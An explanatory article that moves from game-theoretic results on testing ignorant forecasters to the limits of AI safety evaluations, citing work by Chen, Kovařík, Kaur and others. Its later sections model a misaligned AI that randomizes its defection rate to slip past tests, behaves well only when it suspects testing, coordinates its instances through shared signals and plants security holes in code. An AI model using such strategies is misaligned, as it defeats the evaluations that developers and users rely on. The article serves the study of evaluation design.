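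The earlier proof fails here because the verdict may depend on infinitely many days, so V may not be continuous. Shmaya instead uses a theorem that Donald Martin published in 1998 about games with infinitely many rounds. In each round, the forecaster announces a probability while nature chooses the weather, and the payoff depends on the entire infinite play. Martin's theorem allows the same reversal as the minimax theorem. If the forecaster knows nature's strategy, it can do well by computing each day's true chance of rain and announcing it. Martin's theorem requires a countable list of possible announcements, so the forecaster rounds each chance to a nearby fraction. The rounding gets finer each day, which keeps its total effect as small as the forecaster likes.

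The result also covers forecasts for the next week or year, even if the length of the forecast period changes from day to day. It does not cover forecasts about events that no finite record can settle. Suppose the tester asks every day for the probability that it will rain on infinitely many days, and accepts the forecaster if the answers converge to 100% when the event happens and to 0% when it doesn't. An expert who knows the true distribution passes with probability one, but an ignorant forecaster cannot guarantee more than an even chance of passing. The tester never learns the verdict, because any finite record is compatible with either outcome. Shmaya also uses the axiom of choice to construct a nonmanipulable test that is not Borel.

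A tester who receives the whole claim in advance knows more, such as what the forecaster expects for the day after tomorrow if it rains tomorrow. But Olszewski and Sandroni show that this extra knowledge doesn't help her if she ignores what the claim implies for later days. They call a test future-independent if any decision to reject depends only on the data so far and on the claim's forecasts up to that date, including what it would have forecast after different weather. An ignorant forecaster can pass any truth-accepting test of this kind, even if the tester has unlimited data. To do better, the tester has to reject some claims partly because of their forecasts for later days, including forecasts that depend on weather that may never occur.

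### Tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure to pass

Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* gives a simple test that does this. Each day, the tester observes a swan, which is either white or black. The forecaster announces a claim about the whole infinite sequence. For each number n, the tester computes the probability, according to the claim, that the first n swans are white but a black one appears later. As n grows, this probability falls to zero for every claim, because no sequence can have its first black swan later than every n. The claim's threshold is the first n, counting from zero, at which the probability is below ε. The tester rejects the claim only if every swan up to the threshold is white and a black swan appears after it. The test is truth-accepting because it rejects a true claim with probability less than ε.

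Some claims say that each swan has the same chance of being black, independently of the others. With ε at 5%, their thresholds are:

| Claimed chance that a swan is black | Threshold (number of white swans) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.02% | 14,978 |
| 0% | 0 |

Randomizing does not protect the forecaster here, because the same history can refute many claims. If the first black swan appears after 14,978 white ones, it refutes every claim in the table. In the weather example, each history refuted only one of the four claims, so choosing among them with a die limited the chance of failure. For any way of randomizing over claims about swans, there is a number so large that the threshold will almost certainly fall below it. If the first black swan appears after more than that many white ones, the forecaster will almost certainly fail.

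The minimax argument does not apply because V is no longer continuous. The test rejects any given claim when the first black swan appears after n white ones and n is at least the claim's threshold. As n grows, these histories approach the one in which all swans are white, where the test accepts the claim. The probability of acceptance therefore jumps from zero to one in the limit, and Fan's theorem applies only when there are no upward jumps of this kind.

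The tester also has to know the forecasts for swans that never appeared. Suppose the first 30 swans are white and the 31st is black. To decide whether the claim's threshold was 30 or less, she needs the claim's probability that the white run would end at swan 31 or later. That depends on forecasts for a longer white run, which did not occur, so a forecaster who announced only one forecast a day would never have stated them.

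Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, proved that nonmanipulable tests exist. No matter how a forecaster randomizes, there are uncountably many histories on which that forecaster is certain to fail their test. The proof assumed the continuum hypothesis, that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it. Olszewski and Sandroni then constructed a test explicitly, without this assumption. They illustrate the difference with a forecaster who claims that every outcome is a fair coin flip when the outcomes follow a repeating pattern, with a 0 in every third period and a 1 otherwise. No researcher can determine whether the tester should reject this claim under Dekel and Feinberg's test, but it is easy to determine under the explicit test.

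Olszewski and Sandroni's test extends the swan test from one history to infinitely many. The tester lists histories so that every finite record is the beginning of at least one of them. For each listed history, she marks the histories that agree with it for a long time and then depart from it. She chooses how long separately for each claim, so that the claim gives the marked histories very little probability. If she allows at most 1/64 for the histories marked around the first listed history, 1/128 for those around the second, and so on, the total is at most 1/32. A version that rejects a claim as soon as the record departs from a listed history after agreeing with it for the chosen time will therefore reject an honest expert at most about 3% of the time.

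### How long rejection can wait

These tests can reject an ignorant forecaster, but they set no limit on how long that takes. In the swan test, a forecaster who claims a 0.02% chance of a black swan cannot fail until at least 14,978 white swans have appeared. At one swan a day, that takes 41 years. The forecaster gets this delay without randomizing, and claiming a smaller chance would lengthen it.

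Olszewski and Sandroni show that the same is true of every truth-accepting test. Suppose the forecaster wants to survive for m days. Consider a second test that rejects a claim only if the original test has definitely rejected it by day m, and otherwise accepts it. The second test never rejects a claim that the original accepts, so it is also truth-accepting, and it always decides by day m. By the theorem for finite tests, some ζ passes it with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, and a forecaster who uses this ζ survives the original test for m days with at least that probability. The argument works for every m and requires only that the original test be truth-accepting, so the tester may use the whole claim however she likes.

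The right ζ depends on m, and no ζ has to work forever. The swan test shows why. The forecaster is safe for longer as the claimed chance of a black swan shrinks from 1% to 0.02% and beyond. In the limit, the claim is that no swan is ever black, and its threshold is zero, so the first black swan refutes it. Olszewski and Sandroni find the same discontinuity in every nonmanipulable test. The strategies that survive for m days have a limit as m grows, but that limit does not protect the forecaster.

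A tester therefore gains something only if she might collect more observations than the number the forecaster chose at the start. With a fixed limit she gains nothing, because a forecaster who knows she will collect at most 10,000 observations can prepare for 10,000.

The tester also cannot avoid the theorem by requiring a definite answer. Dekel and Feinberg point out that if a test must eventually either accept or reject a claim on every history, then there is a single date by which it has done so on all of them. Such a test is finite, so the theorem applies. A nonmanipulable test has to leave some claims permanently undecided on some histories. For example, if every swan is white, the tester never finally accepts or rejects the claim that 10% of swans are black. She still has not rejected it after a million white swans, although almost any statistician would have dismissed it long before.

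### What a topologically large set of failures means

The explicit test has a stronger property than the swan test. No matter how the forecaster randomizes, the histories on which it is certain to fail form what Olszewski and Sandroni call a topologically large set. This notion of size doesn't use probabilities. A set of histories is nowhere dense if every finite record can be extended so that no history beginning with the extended record is in the set. A countable union of nowhere dense sets is small, or "first category", and the complement of a small set is large.

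A large set of failures means that after any number of days, however favorable, the data can still continue in a way that leads to certain rejection. In the swan test, by contrast, a black swan on the first day rules out rejection for every claim with a threshold above zero.

But a topologically large set can have a very small probability. For example, the fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed, and the first can be covered with an interval of length 1/200, the second with one of length 1/400, and so on. The intervals have a total length of at most 1/100, yet every stretch of the line between 0 and 1, however short, overlaps some of them. The covered set is therefore topologically large, but a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has at most a 1% chance of falling in it. The tests build their rejection sets the same way, because they would reject honest experts if those sets were not improbable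 according to the claim.

Dekel and Feinberg acknowledge that the histories on which their test is certain to reject a given randomizing forecaster can have a combined probability of zero. This happens under any distribution that gives no single infinite history a positive probability, such as the one produced by endless fair coin flips.

Olszewski and Sandroni prove a more general limit. For any distribution and any truth-accepting test with unlimited data, the forecaster can randomize so that, with probability as close to one as desired under that distribution, the history will be one on which the forecaster is unlikely to fail. To prove this, they replace the test with a finite one whose rejection sets are almost the same according to the chosen distribution, then apply the theorem for finite tests. The result also holds for any finite number of distributions at once. A forecaster who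 can list a thousand plausible models of the weather can therefore make failure unlikely under every one of them, without knowing which is right.

So whether these tests deter an ignorant forecaster depends on how the forecaster treats uncertainty. The earlier contract pays 1 for a claim and takes back 4 after a rejection. With ε at 5%, an informed expert expects to gain at least 0.8. An ignorant forecaster who judges the offer by its worst case declines, because there is a history on which rejection is certain and the forecaster would lose 3. But a less pessimistic forecaster, who considers such histories unlikely, may accept. Olszewski and Sandroni also assume that the forecaster cares as much about a distant penalty as about an immediate one, which is a strong assumption if the penalty can be 41 years away.

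They do not recommend their test for practical use. They think it makes rejecting an ignorant forecaster possible but not likely, and that a claim that passes need not be close to the truth. Dekel and Feinberg worry instead that their own result is "perhaps too strong". Their proof works even if the only data are a single number between 0 and 1, drawn once, and they find it suspicious that one observation could reveal so much about the distribution behind it. They suggest studying what testers can do if they start out knowing more about the possible distributions.

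## When one randomized policy passes every test of conduct

The theorem for finite tests relies on a truthful reply, which a system in a conduct test does not have. But the minimax theorem does not depend on truth, so it also applies to conduct tests, provided the system has a good reply to every mixture of tests.

### The test-suite game

Suppose a tester publishes a suite of k conduct tests. A policy is a rule for how the system responds to every prompt, and a deterministic policy involves no chance. If prompts and responses have a maximum length, the system has finitely many deterministic policies. Let p(π, j) be the probability that policy π passes test j. The system may also use a mixed policy, drawing one deterministic policy at random before testing starts and following it throughout.

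One mixed policy passes every test with probability at least v exactly when, for all weights w₁, …, wₖ that are nonnegative and sum to one, some deterministic policy π satisfies

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,p(\pi,j)\ \ge\ v.$$

This condition is an application of the minimax theorem, not a published result about AI. One direction follows from averaging. If a mixed policy passes every test with probability at least v, then its weighted average is at least v for any weighting of the tests, so some policy in the mixture also averages at least v under that weighting. The other direction needs the theorem. If for every weighting there is a policy that averages at least v, then a single mixture passes every test with probability at least v. Hart points out that the theorem's premise and conclusion are equivalent, and that policies without randomizing are enough to establish the premise.

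Weighting the tests in the suite gives a benchmark whose score is the weighted share of tests that a system passes. The condition holds if, for every choice of weights, some policy scores at least v, even if no single policy does well under all of them.

Suppose two tests send the same prompt, a request for instructions on opening a locked car. The answer test accepts only a helpful answer, because most people who ask have lost their keys. The refusal test accepts only a refusal, because the person might be a thief. If the answer test has weight w, "always answer" scores w and "always refuse" scores 1 − w. The better of the two scores at least 1/2, and exactly 1/2 when the weights are equal, so the highest possible v is 1/2. A system that chooses between the two policies by flipping a fair coin passes each test half the time.

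That guarantee applies to each test separately. The system fails at least one test whichever way the coin lands. If the tester requires a pass on both, she has combined them into a single test, where randomizing cannot help. A mixed policy's chance of passing a single test is an average over the policies in the mixture, so it cannot exceed the chance of the best one.

Randomizing does not raise the average score either. Suppose the suite also has 98 tests that any sensible system passes. "Always answer" passes 99 of the 100 tests, and the coin flipper also passes 99 on average. But a tester who knows the policy "always answer" can pick a test that it is certain to fail, whereas the coin flipper has at least an even chance of passing any test she picks.

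### Ten repetitions

Suppose each test sends the prompt ten times and accepts only if all ten responses are right. A system that flips the coin once and sticks to the result still passes each test with probability 1/2. A system that flips the coin again for every prompt (per-call randomization) passes only if all ten flips come up the right way, which has probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024.

Changing the odds of answering does not help. Suppose the system answers the i-th prompt with probability qᵢ, independently of its other responses. Its probability of passing the answer test is the product of the qᵢ, and its probability of passing the refusal test is the product of the 1 − qᵢ. Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, these two probabilities multiply to at most 4⁻¹⁰, so the smaller of them is at most 2⁻¹⁰.

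The single flip requires memory. Kuhn's theorem covers only players with perfect recall. Kuhn also proved the converse, that if separate draws at each move can reproduce every mixed strategy, the game must have perfect recall. Foo and Schipper (2025) point out in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that most textbooks leave out the converse.

*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives a small example of how randomizing can fail when a player forgets an earlier choice. A player chooses a or b, forgets the choice, and then chooses c or d. The player wants to produce the pairs ac and bd with probability 1/2 each. If the player chooses a with probability p and c with probability q, the unwanted pair ad has probability p(1 − q). This is zero only if p = 0, in which case ac never occurs, or q = 1, in which case bd never occurs. Two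 calls of the locked-car tests have the same structure if each arrives in a fresh conversation.

In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a player absentminded if it cannot tell whether it has been in the same situation before. They leave mixed strategies out of their model of AI testing because these "imply a form of memory mechanism". *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) likewise treats a separate random draw for each decision as the more natural choice for players who forget. So a tester who resets the system between prompts can cut the system's guaranteed probability of passing from 1/2 to 1/1,024 without changing the questions.

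The minimax step fails here even though its premise still holds. "Always answer" and "always refuse" need no memory, so for every weighting, one of them still scores at least 1/2. But the system can no longer mix the two policies, because the set of policies available to it is not convex. A system that answers each prompt with probability q passes the answer test with probability q¹⁰ and the refusal test with probability (1 − q)¹⁰. Plotting these two probabilities as q goes from 0 to 1 gives a curve that passes close to the origin. Choosing between the two policies with a single coin flip would give points on the straight line between the curve's ends.

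Without memory, the order of moves also matters. If the tester must first announce how likely she is to use each test, the system can prepare for the likelier one and pass with probability at least 1/2. If the system must fix its odds first, the tester can choose the test it is less likely to pass and limit its chance of passing to 1/1,024.

The game has no Nash equilibrium in per-call strategies, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one side would gain by changing its own. Whatever odds the tester uses, the system does best by always answering or always refusing, and the tester then gains by switching to the test that policy fails. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) notes that such equilibria may not exist even when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

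A system without memory resembles a team whose members agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate during play. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) shows how much such a team can lose because its members must randomize separately. In a game with n players, including one adversary, and m actions for each, a shared random draw can multiply the team's guaranteed payoff by at most mⁿ⁻², and some games reach this limit. Ten calls and one tester make eleven players with two actions each, so the limit is 2⁹, or 512. This is exactly the ratio of 1/2 to 1/1,024, so the locked-car tests are as bad as possible for a system without memory.

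Per-call odds can also be hard to choose. Basilico and colleagues note that a team with a shared draw can find its best strategy by linear programming, a standard, fairly fast method. Without a shared draw, the payoff is a polynomial in the odds, like q¹⁰ above, and Tewolde and colleagues point out that finding the best strategy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every problem. The difficulty may be smaller in practice. Simple methods that improve the odds step by step reached the best possible value in the benchmark problems they highlight where that value was known.

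The system doesn't need memory if the calls have something else in common. Suppose all ten prompts show the same date. A system that answers on even dates and refuses on odd ones will give ten matching responses without any record of the earlier calls. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, observe that such signals, when correlated across tests, can help a misaligned AI coordinate its instances and escape detection for longer. A fixed seed for the random-number generator could serve the same purpose. But a tester who knows the rule about dates can choose which day to run the refusal test, so the common signal must be one she cannot predict or control.

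A system also has to know its options before it can randomize over them. Foo and Schipper study players who are unaware of some possible actions when the game begins. Such a player cannot include those actions in an initial draw and has to decide about them when they come up.

### Tests that count how often

A single draw works better than separate draws when the tester requires ten right responses out of ten, but separate draws can do better when the tester requires fewer. The table shows how often three strategies pass each locked-car test when the tester requires a minimum number of right responses out of ten.

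| Right responses required | One coin flip for all ten calls | A new coin flip for each call | Alternate answers and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 8 | 50% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 6 | 50% | 37.7% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 62.3% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 82.8% | 100% |

If the tester requires six or more right responses out of ten, no set of responses satisfies both tests, so no strategy can guarantee more than a 1/2 chance of passing. If she requires five or fewer, a system that can keep count passes both by alternating, without randomizing. A system without memory cannot alternate, but it can flip a coin on each call, which works nearly as well when the requirement is loose and the run is long. With 100 calls and a requirement of 40 right responses, it passes each test about 98% of the time.

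The tester could also require variety, for example by passing the system only if it answers four to six of the ten prompts. A system that flips a coin once and repeats the result always fails this test, while one that flips again for each prompt passes about 66% of the time. So if a system has no memory, neither way of randomizing can replace the other.

Chen and colleagues show how a frequency test can change the behavior of a misaligned AI. In their model, a developer runs a series of tests and then decides whether to deploy the AI. In each test, and again in deployment, the AI chooses between an action the developer considers good and one the developer considers bad. The AI cannot tell the tests from deployment or remember its earlier choices, so it has to choose the good action with the same probability every time. If deployed, it gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good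 one, and it gets nothing if it is not deployed.

Suppose the developer deploys the AI only if the share of good actions in the tests reaches some cutoff. With many tests, the AI will almost certainly pass if its probability of good behavior is slightly above the cutoff, and almost certainly fail if it is slightly below. The AI's best reply is therefore to stay just above the cutoff, unless that requires a probability of good behavior greater than R/(R + 1), at which point deployment is no longer worth having.

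With R = 4, that limit is 80%. A cutoff just below 80% leads to an AI that passes almost every time and misbehaves in about one deployment in five. If a bad action does 1 unit of damage, deploying this AI does more good than harm on average only if a good action is worth more than 1/4 of a unit. If it is worth less, Chen and colleagues find that the developer does better with a test that requires good behavior every time.

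### Why harmful conduct is different from an ignorant forecast

In the forecasting theorems, the minimax premise follows from the fairness of the test, because the tester cannot rule out the truthful reply without rejecting honest experts. A fair suite of conduct tests must likewise accept a system that behaves well, so good behavior is a reply to every weighting of the tests. A policy that behaves well everywhere, including after deployment, passes every test without randomizing and gives the tester the conduct she wanted, but fairness does not guarantee that a harmful policy can pass.

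Finding out what a harmful system can achieve requires limiting the game to policies with a harm rate of at least h. A policy's harm rate is the probability that it responds harmfully to a prompt drawn at random from deployment conditions. A mixture's harm rate is the average of its members' rates, so a mixture of permitted policies is also permitted, and the earlier condition still applies. One harmful policy, possibly mixed, passes every test with probability at least v exactly when, for every weighting of the tests, some harmful policy has an average pass probability of at least v.

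A single test can limit v. The tester draws one prompt at random from deployment conditions and rejects the system if its response is harmful. A policy with harm rate h passes with probability 1 − h, and more harmful policies pass less often. The tester can put all the weight on this test, so v cannot exceed 1 − h for any suite that includes it. The same cap applies to both kinds of randomizing because they are equivalent when there is only one call.

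A system that does harm 30% of the time passes at most 70% of the time, however it randomizes. This limit is weak when harm is rare. A system that does harm 1% of the time may still pass 99% of the time, so catching it reliably takes many more trials.

Chen and colleagues' model illustrates the cap. Suppose the AI has to pass a single test before deployment, and R is again 4.

| The AI's strategy | Harm rate | Chance of passing | Average payoff to the AI |
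|---|---|---|---|
| Always behave well | 0% | 100% | −1 |
| Always behave badly | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| One coin flip between these two | 50% | 50% | −0.5 |
| Behave well with probability 40% at each call | 60% | 40% | +0.8 |

In every row, the chance of passing equals one minus the harm rate. The single coin flip gains the AI nothing, because the AI passes only when it has drawn the policy of always behaving well. Separate draws for each call let it behave well in the test and badly in deployment, and its average payoff is highest when it behaves well with probability 40%. The misaligned AI therefore benefits here from per-call randomization, which was useless in the test with ten repetitions, but it also fails the test 60% of the time.

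Tewolde and colleagues extend this kind of model to several test scenarios, such as a self-driving car in the city, on the highway and in bad weather. An AI may then misbehave in one scenario but behave perfectly in another because it hopes to be deployed. The cap still holds for the overall harm rate if the tester draws each scenario as often as it occurs in deployment. If she tests only city driving, the cap does not limit harm on the highway.

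All of this assumes that the AI cannot recognize the test. In the example above, an AI that could recognize it would behave well during the test, pass every time, and earn 4 by misbehaving afterward. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from ordinary products. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, but rejected them after a firmware update that took effect months later. Neither product needed to randomize, because a system that can recognize a test can defeat it with a deterministic policy.

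Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI that recognizes deployment only occasionally, when it sees a sign that never appears in simulated tests. If it behaves well except when it sees the sign, it passes any number of these tests and still does harm as often as the sign appears. The cap would apply to a trial that used a prompt drawn from real deployment, because such prompts sometimes include the sign, but it does not apply to the simulations.

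The cap can be adjusted for imperfect simulations. If no set of prompts differs in probability by more than d between the test and deployment, a policy with a harm rate of h passes with probability at most 1 − h + d. Suppose the sign appears in 5% of deployment prompts and never in tests, and the two are otherwise alike. Then d is 5%, and a policy that does harm exactly when the sign appears also has a harm rate of 5%. The cap on its chance of passing is therefore 100%, so the test gives no protection against it.

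The tester also has to recognize harm when it occurs. If a policy does harm at rate h and she notices only a fraction r of its harmful responses, the policy passes with probability 1 − rh. A policy that does harm 10% of the time passes 95% of the time if she notices half of its harmful responses. Kovařík and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the AI has an action that partly serves its own aims and looks to the tester exactly like good behavior. An AI that does only this kind of harm is certain to pass, even if the tester draws every prompt from real deployment.

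## How many trials it takes to catch rare misconduct

A system that does harm 1% of the time has a 99% chance of passing one trial, but its chances fall with every further trial. If it misbehaves with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, its chance of a clean record over n trials is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With p at 1%, that is 90% after ten trials, 37% after a hundred and just under 5% after 299. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of missing such a system therefore needs 299 clean trials. For rarer misconduct the number grows in proportion to 1/p, and 3/p trials are always enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a system with a given rate of misconduct would show none:

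| Rate of misconduct | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials | Trials for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

Seven of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed have at least 299 prompts, enough to reliably catch misconduct that happens once in a hundred trials. The largest has only 2,100, too few for misconduct that happens once in a thousand. A tester who sees no misconduct in 520 trials can still say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 174. After 2,100 clean trials, the tester can say it is below 1 in 701.

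The formula applies when the system randomizes separately on each call. A system that can carry out a mixed strategy could instead randomize once before testing, with a 1% chance of misbehaving on every call and a 99% chance of never misbehaving. It would pass 99% of the time whether the tester ran one trial or a million. This does the tester little harm if the same draw also governs deployment, because any system that passes will then never misbehave.

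Real benchmarks lie in between, since many of their prompts are variations on a few templates and tend to get similar responses. If 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts by Kaur's rule of thumb. The tester would then need roughly 1,000 prompts to match 299 independent ones. A conversation in which an expert sends a model a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, counts as one trial.

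### What a clean record is worth

Developers often want to claim more than an upper bound, for example that a new model does harm half as often as an old one. Kaur therefore asks how strongly a clean record favors a rate of p/2 over a rate of p. The answer depends on how probable the record is at the higher rate relative to the lower one:

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}.$$

Suppose the tester considers two misconduct rates equally likely and then sees 520 clean trials. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.07, and the probability she assigns to the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and that probability falls only to 44%.

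For small p, the logarithm of the ratio is about −np/2. A clean record cuts the odds at least in half only if np/2 is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. With 100,000 trials, this requires p to be at least about 1.4 in 100,000, however varied the prompts are.

The boundary depends on several choices. Kaur assumes that a tester can run at most 100,000 independent trials, and compares each rate with half that rate. Halving the odds that a system is unsafe is also a weak standard. A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks it 100 times worse to deploy an unsafe system than to delay a safe one, should want the odds cut by a factor of 100. That moves the boundary up to about 9 in 100,000. Counting borderline responses as harmful can help, because it raises the rate the tester is trying to detect. Kaur does not say that any particular kind of harm falls below the boundary, since nobody has reliable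 figures for the rarest kinds.

One harmful response can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean record, depending on the rates being compared. If the true rate is either 1 in 100,000 or half that, 520 clean trials barely change the odds, while one harmful response in 520 trials nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. If the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, one harmful response in 520 trials favors the lower rate by almost seven to one, because about five would be expected at the higher rate.

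A tester can also learn more from each trial by searching for harm instead of sampling prompts. Suppose skilled attackers succeed in 90% of campaigns against models that have a dangerous capability and 10% of campaigns against models that don't. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that a model has the capability by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean trials if a dangerous model misbehaved in 1 of every 1,000. But the tester has to know both success rates. She can measure the 90% on a reference model known to have the capability, though Kaur warns that this figure will be too high for a model that behaves differently once it infers that it is being tested.

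### A system that chooses its own rate

Kovařík and colleagues show how much the arithmetic changes when the system can choose how often to misbehave. In their example, a company runs an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it sees no misconduct, uses the assistant 10,000 times. The assistant can comply by writing secure code or defect by writing code with a security hole. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it prefers to defect in real use.

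If a misaligned assistant defects on 1% of tasks no matter what, its chance of passing a 1,000-task test is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean record would then be very strong evidence that the assistant is aligned.

Suppose instead that a misaligned assistant picks the defection rate p that suits it best. It can't tell tests from real use and remembers nothing between tasks, so the same p applies to both. In real use, each defection is worth 1 to the assistant and each act of compliance is worth c. Rejection is worth 0. With N tests and M uses, its expected payoff is

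$$(1-p)^N\,M\,\bigl[\,p+(1-p)\,c\,\bigr].$$

M multiplies everything, so the number of uses does not affect the best rate. If q = 1 − p is the rate of compliance, the assistant needs to maximize $q^N[1-(1-c)q]$. The derivative of this expression is

$$q^{N-1}\bigl[\,N-(N+1)(1-c)\,q\,\bigr],$$

which is positive when q is small and reaches zero at q = N/((N+1)(1−c)). As long as this value is at most one, the best defection rate is

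$$p^*=1-\frac{1}{1-c}\cdot\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

If the assistant gains nothing from compliance, c is 0 and the best rate is 1/(N+1), here 1/1,001. The assistant then passes about 37% of the time, and if it passes, it writes about 10 security holes in 10,000 uses. So the company catches most misaligned assistants, but far fewer than the fixed-rate calculation implied.

If the assistant values compliance at a fraction c of the value of a defection, it loses that value when it is rejected. Raising its defection rate from zero to a small p gains it about p(1 − c) per use, but also raises its risk of rejection by about Np, which reduces its expected value by about Npc per use. The gain is larger only if c is below 1/(N+1). With N = 1,000, the best rate is therefore zero once compliance is worth at least 1/1,001 of a defection, and the assistant never defects in tests or in use.

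The effect of adding tests depends heavily on c. Each cell below gives the best defection rate, followed by the chance of passing.

| Number of tests | Compliance costs 1/4 of what a defection gains | Compliance is worth nothing | Compliance is worth 1/100 of a defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60%, passes 40% | 50%, passes 50% | 49%, passes 51% |
| 10 | 27%, passes 4% | 9%, passes 39% | 8%, passes 43% |
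| 100 | 21%, almost never passes | 1%, passes 37% | 0%, always passes |
| 1,000 | 20%, almost never passes | 0.1%, passes 37% | 0%, always passes |

When compliance is worth nothing, the chance of passing never drops below 1/e, or 36.8%, no matter how many tests the company runs. More tests still help, because the assistants that pass do less harm. Increasing the number of tests from 1,000 to 2,000 would reduce the security holes they write from about 10 to about 5.

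Kovařík and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such models. In this model, the company can make the expected harm as small as it likes by running enough tests, but only if the assistant never knows when it is in real use and the company recognizes every defection.

### Hiding whether a task is a test

The case in which an AI gives up 1/4 as much by complying as it gains by defecting is Chen and colleagues' model with R = 4. They separate two benefits of keeping the AI unsure whether a task is real. The screening effect is that a misaligned AI sometimes misbehaves in a test, because the task might be its chance to act in the real world. The disciplining effect is that an AI that reaches deployment still behaves well some of the time, because the task might be a test. The tester in this model can publish her rule and the number of tests, unlike a tester who hides her rule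 from a forecaster. She hides only whether the current task is a test.

With enough tests, she can get nearly all of either benefit. If she requires good behavior in every test, she deploys almost no misaligned systems. If she instead uses the cutoff just below 80% from the earlier example, she deploys almost all of them, but they behave well about 80% of the time.

The better choice depends on what a good action is worth to her. Suppose she gains one unit from each good action and loses one from each bad action, and half of all systems are misaligned. Perfect screening earns her 0.5 on average, because she deploys only the aligned half. The cutoff earns her 0.8 on average, because each aligned system brings in 1 and each misaligned one brings in 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

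The cutoff works only if the tester can commit to it. If misaligned systems behaved well 80% of the time, she would want to deploy every system, whatever its test results. But a misaligned system that expects this has no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues show that without commitment she can never do better than she would with perfect screening. In this example, two tests are enough to reach that limit of 0.5. Misaligned systems behave well half the time, which makes her indifferent about deploying them.

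A tester who cannot erase the AI's memory can draw the number of tests at random. Suppose she picks a number from 0 to 99, each equally likely, and deploys the AI after that many tests if it has behaved well in all of them. The AI knows how many tasks it has done, but not whether the next is a test or the deployment. Its best plan is to misbehave on the first task, because every task is equally likely from the outset to be the deployment, and waiting risks behaving well in deployment. The tester then catches it 99% of the time. By giving some numbers more weight than others, she can induce it to behave well until the last possible task.

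The table shows the most that the tester can earn in each case, or can approach by adding tests.

| | Tester can commit | Tester cannot commit |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no memory of earlier tasks | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| AI has memory, number of tests is random | 0.8 | 0 |

The zero in the last cell is what she would earn without any tests. The random plan sometimes requires her to deploy an AI after few or no tests, and when the time comes, she would rather not. After 99 tests, the AI would know that the next task was real and would misbehave, so a tester who was unwilling to deploy it at the start has no reason to do so then. The 98th test is then the last that could lead to deployment, but the same reasoning rules out deploying after that test too, and so on back to the beginning. Erasing the AI's memory removes the problem because the AI never knows it has reached the last task.

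### Signs that appear only in deployment

In practice, an AI may see clues about whether a task is real. Chen and colleagues prove that screening still works with enough tests if every clue appears in tests with at least some fixed probability, even if it is far more common in deployment. The AI must misbehave fairly often after at least one kind of clue, or deployment would not be worth having for it. That clue will appear repeatedly in the tests, so the tester will eventually see the AI misbehave.

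The proof fails if some sign appears only in deployment. Suppose an unmistakable sign of this kind appears in a share Q of real uses, and return to the coding assistant that gains nothing from compliance. It defects whenever it sees the sign. If it also defects at rate p when it doesn't, its expected payoff is

$$(1-p)^N\,M\,\bigl[\,p+(1-p)\,Q\,\bigr],$$

which is the earlier formula with Q in place of c. So once Q is at least 1/(N+1), the assistant does best by never defecting without the sign. With 1,000 tests, a sign in 1 of every 1,000 uses is enough. The assistant then always passes and writes about 10 security holes, as many as before, although 63% of such assistants used to fail. With a sign in 5% of uses, it writes 500 and still always passes, however many tests the company runs.

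Kovařík and colleagues point out that if most tests are recognizable and deployment is not, a task with no sign of being a test is probably real. A misaligned AI then does best to defect on such tasks. Some of them will still be tests, and each extra test without a sign is another chance to catch it.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, quantifies what a tester can learn from inputs and outputs alone. If a sign appears in 1 of every 1,000 test inputs, a tester needs 1,000 inputs on average to see it once, and about 2,996 for a 95% chance of seeing it. The sign can be unrelated to testing, as in one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car that rarely encounters snow in tests but whose owner lives where it snows.

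Let ε be the share of test inputs with the sign, δ the share of deployment inputs, and L the extra harm that an unsafe system does when it sees the sign. If the tester draws m inputs at random from her test distribution, then any method of estimating the deployment risk has an expected error, for a safe system or an unsafe one, of at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

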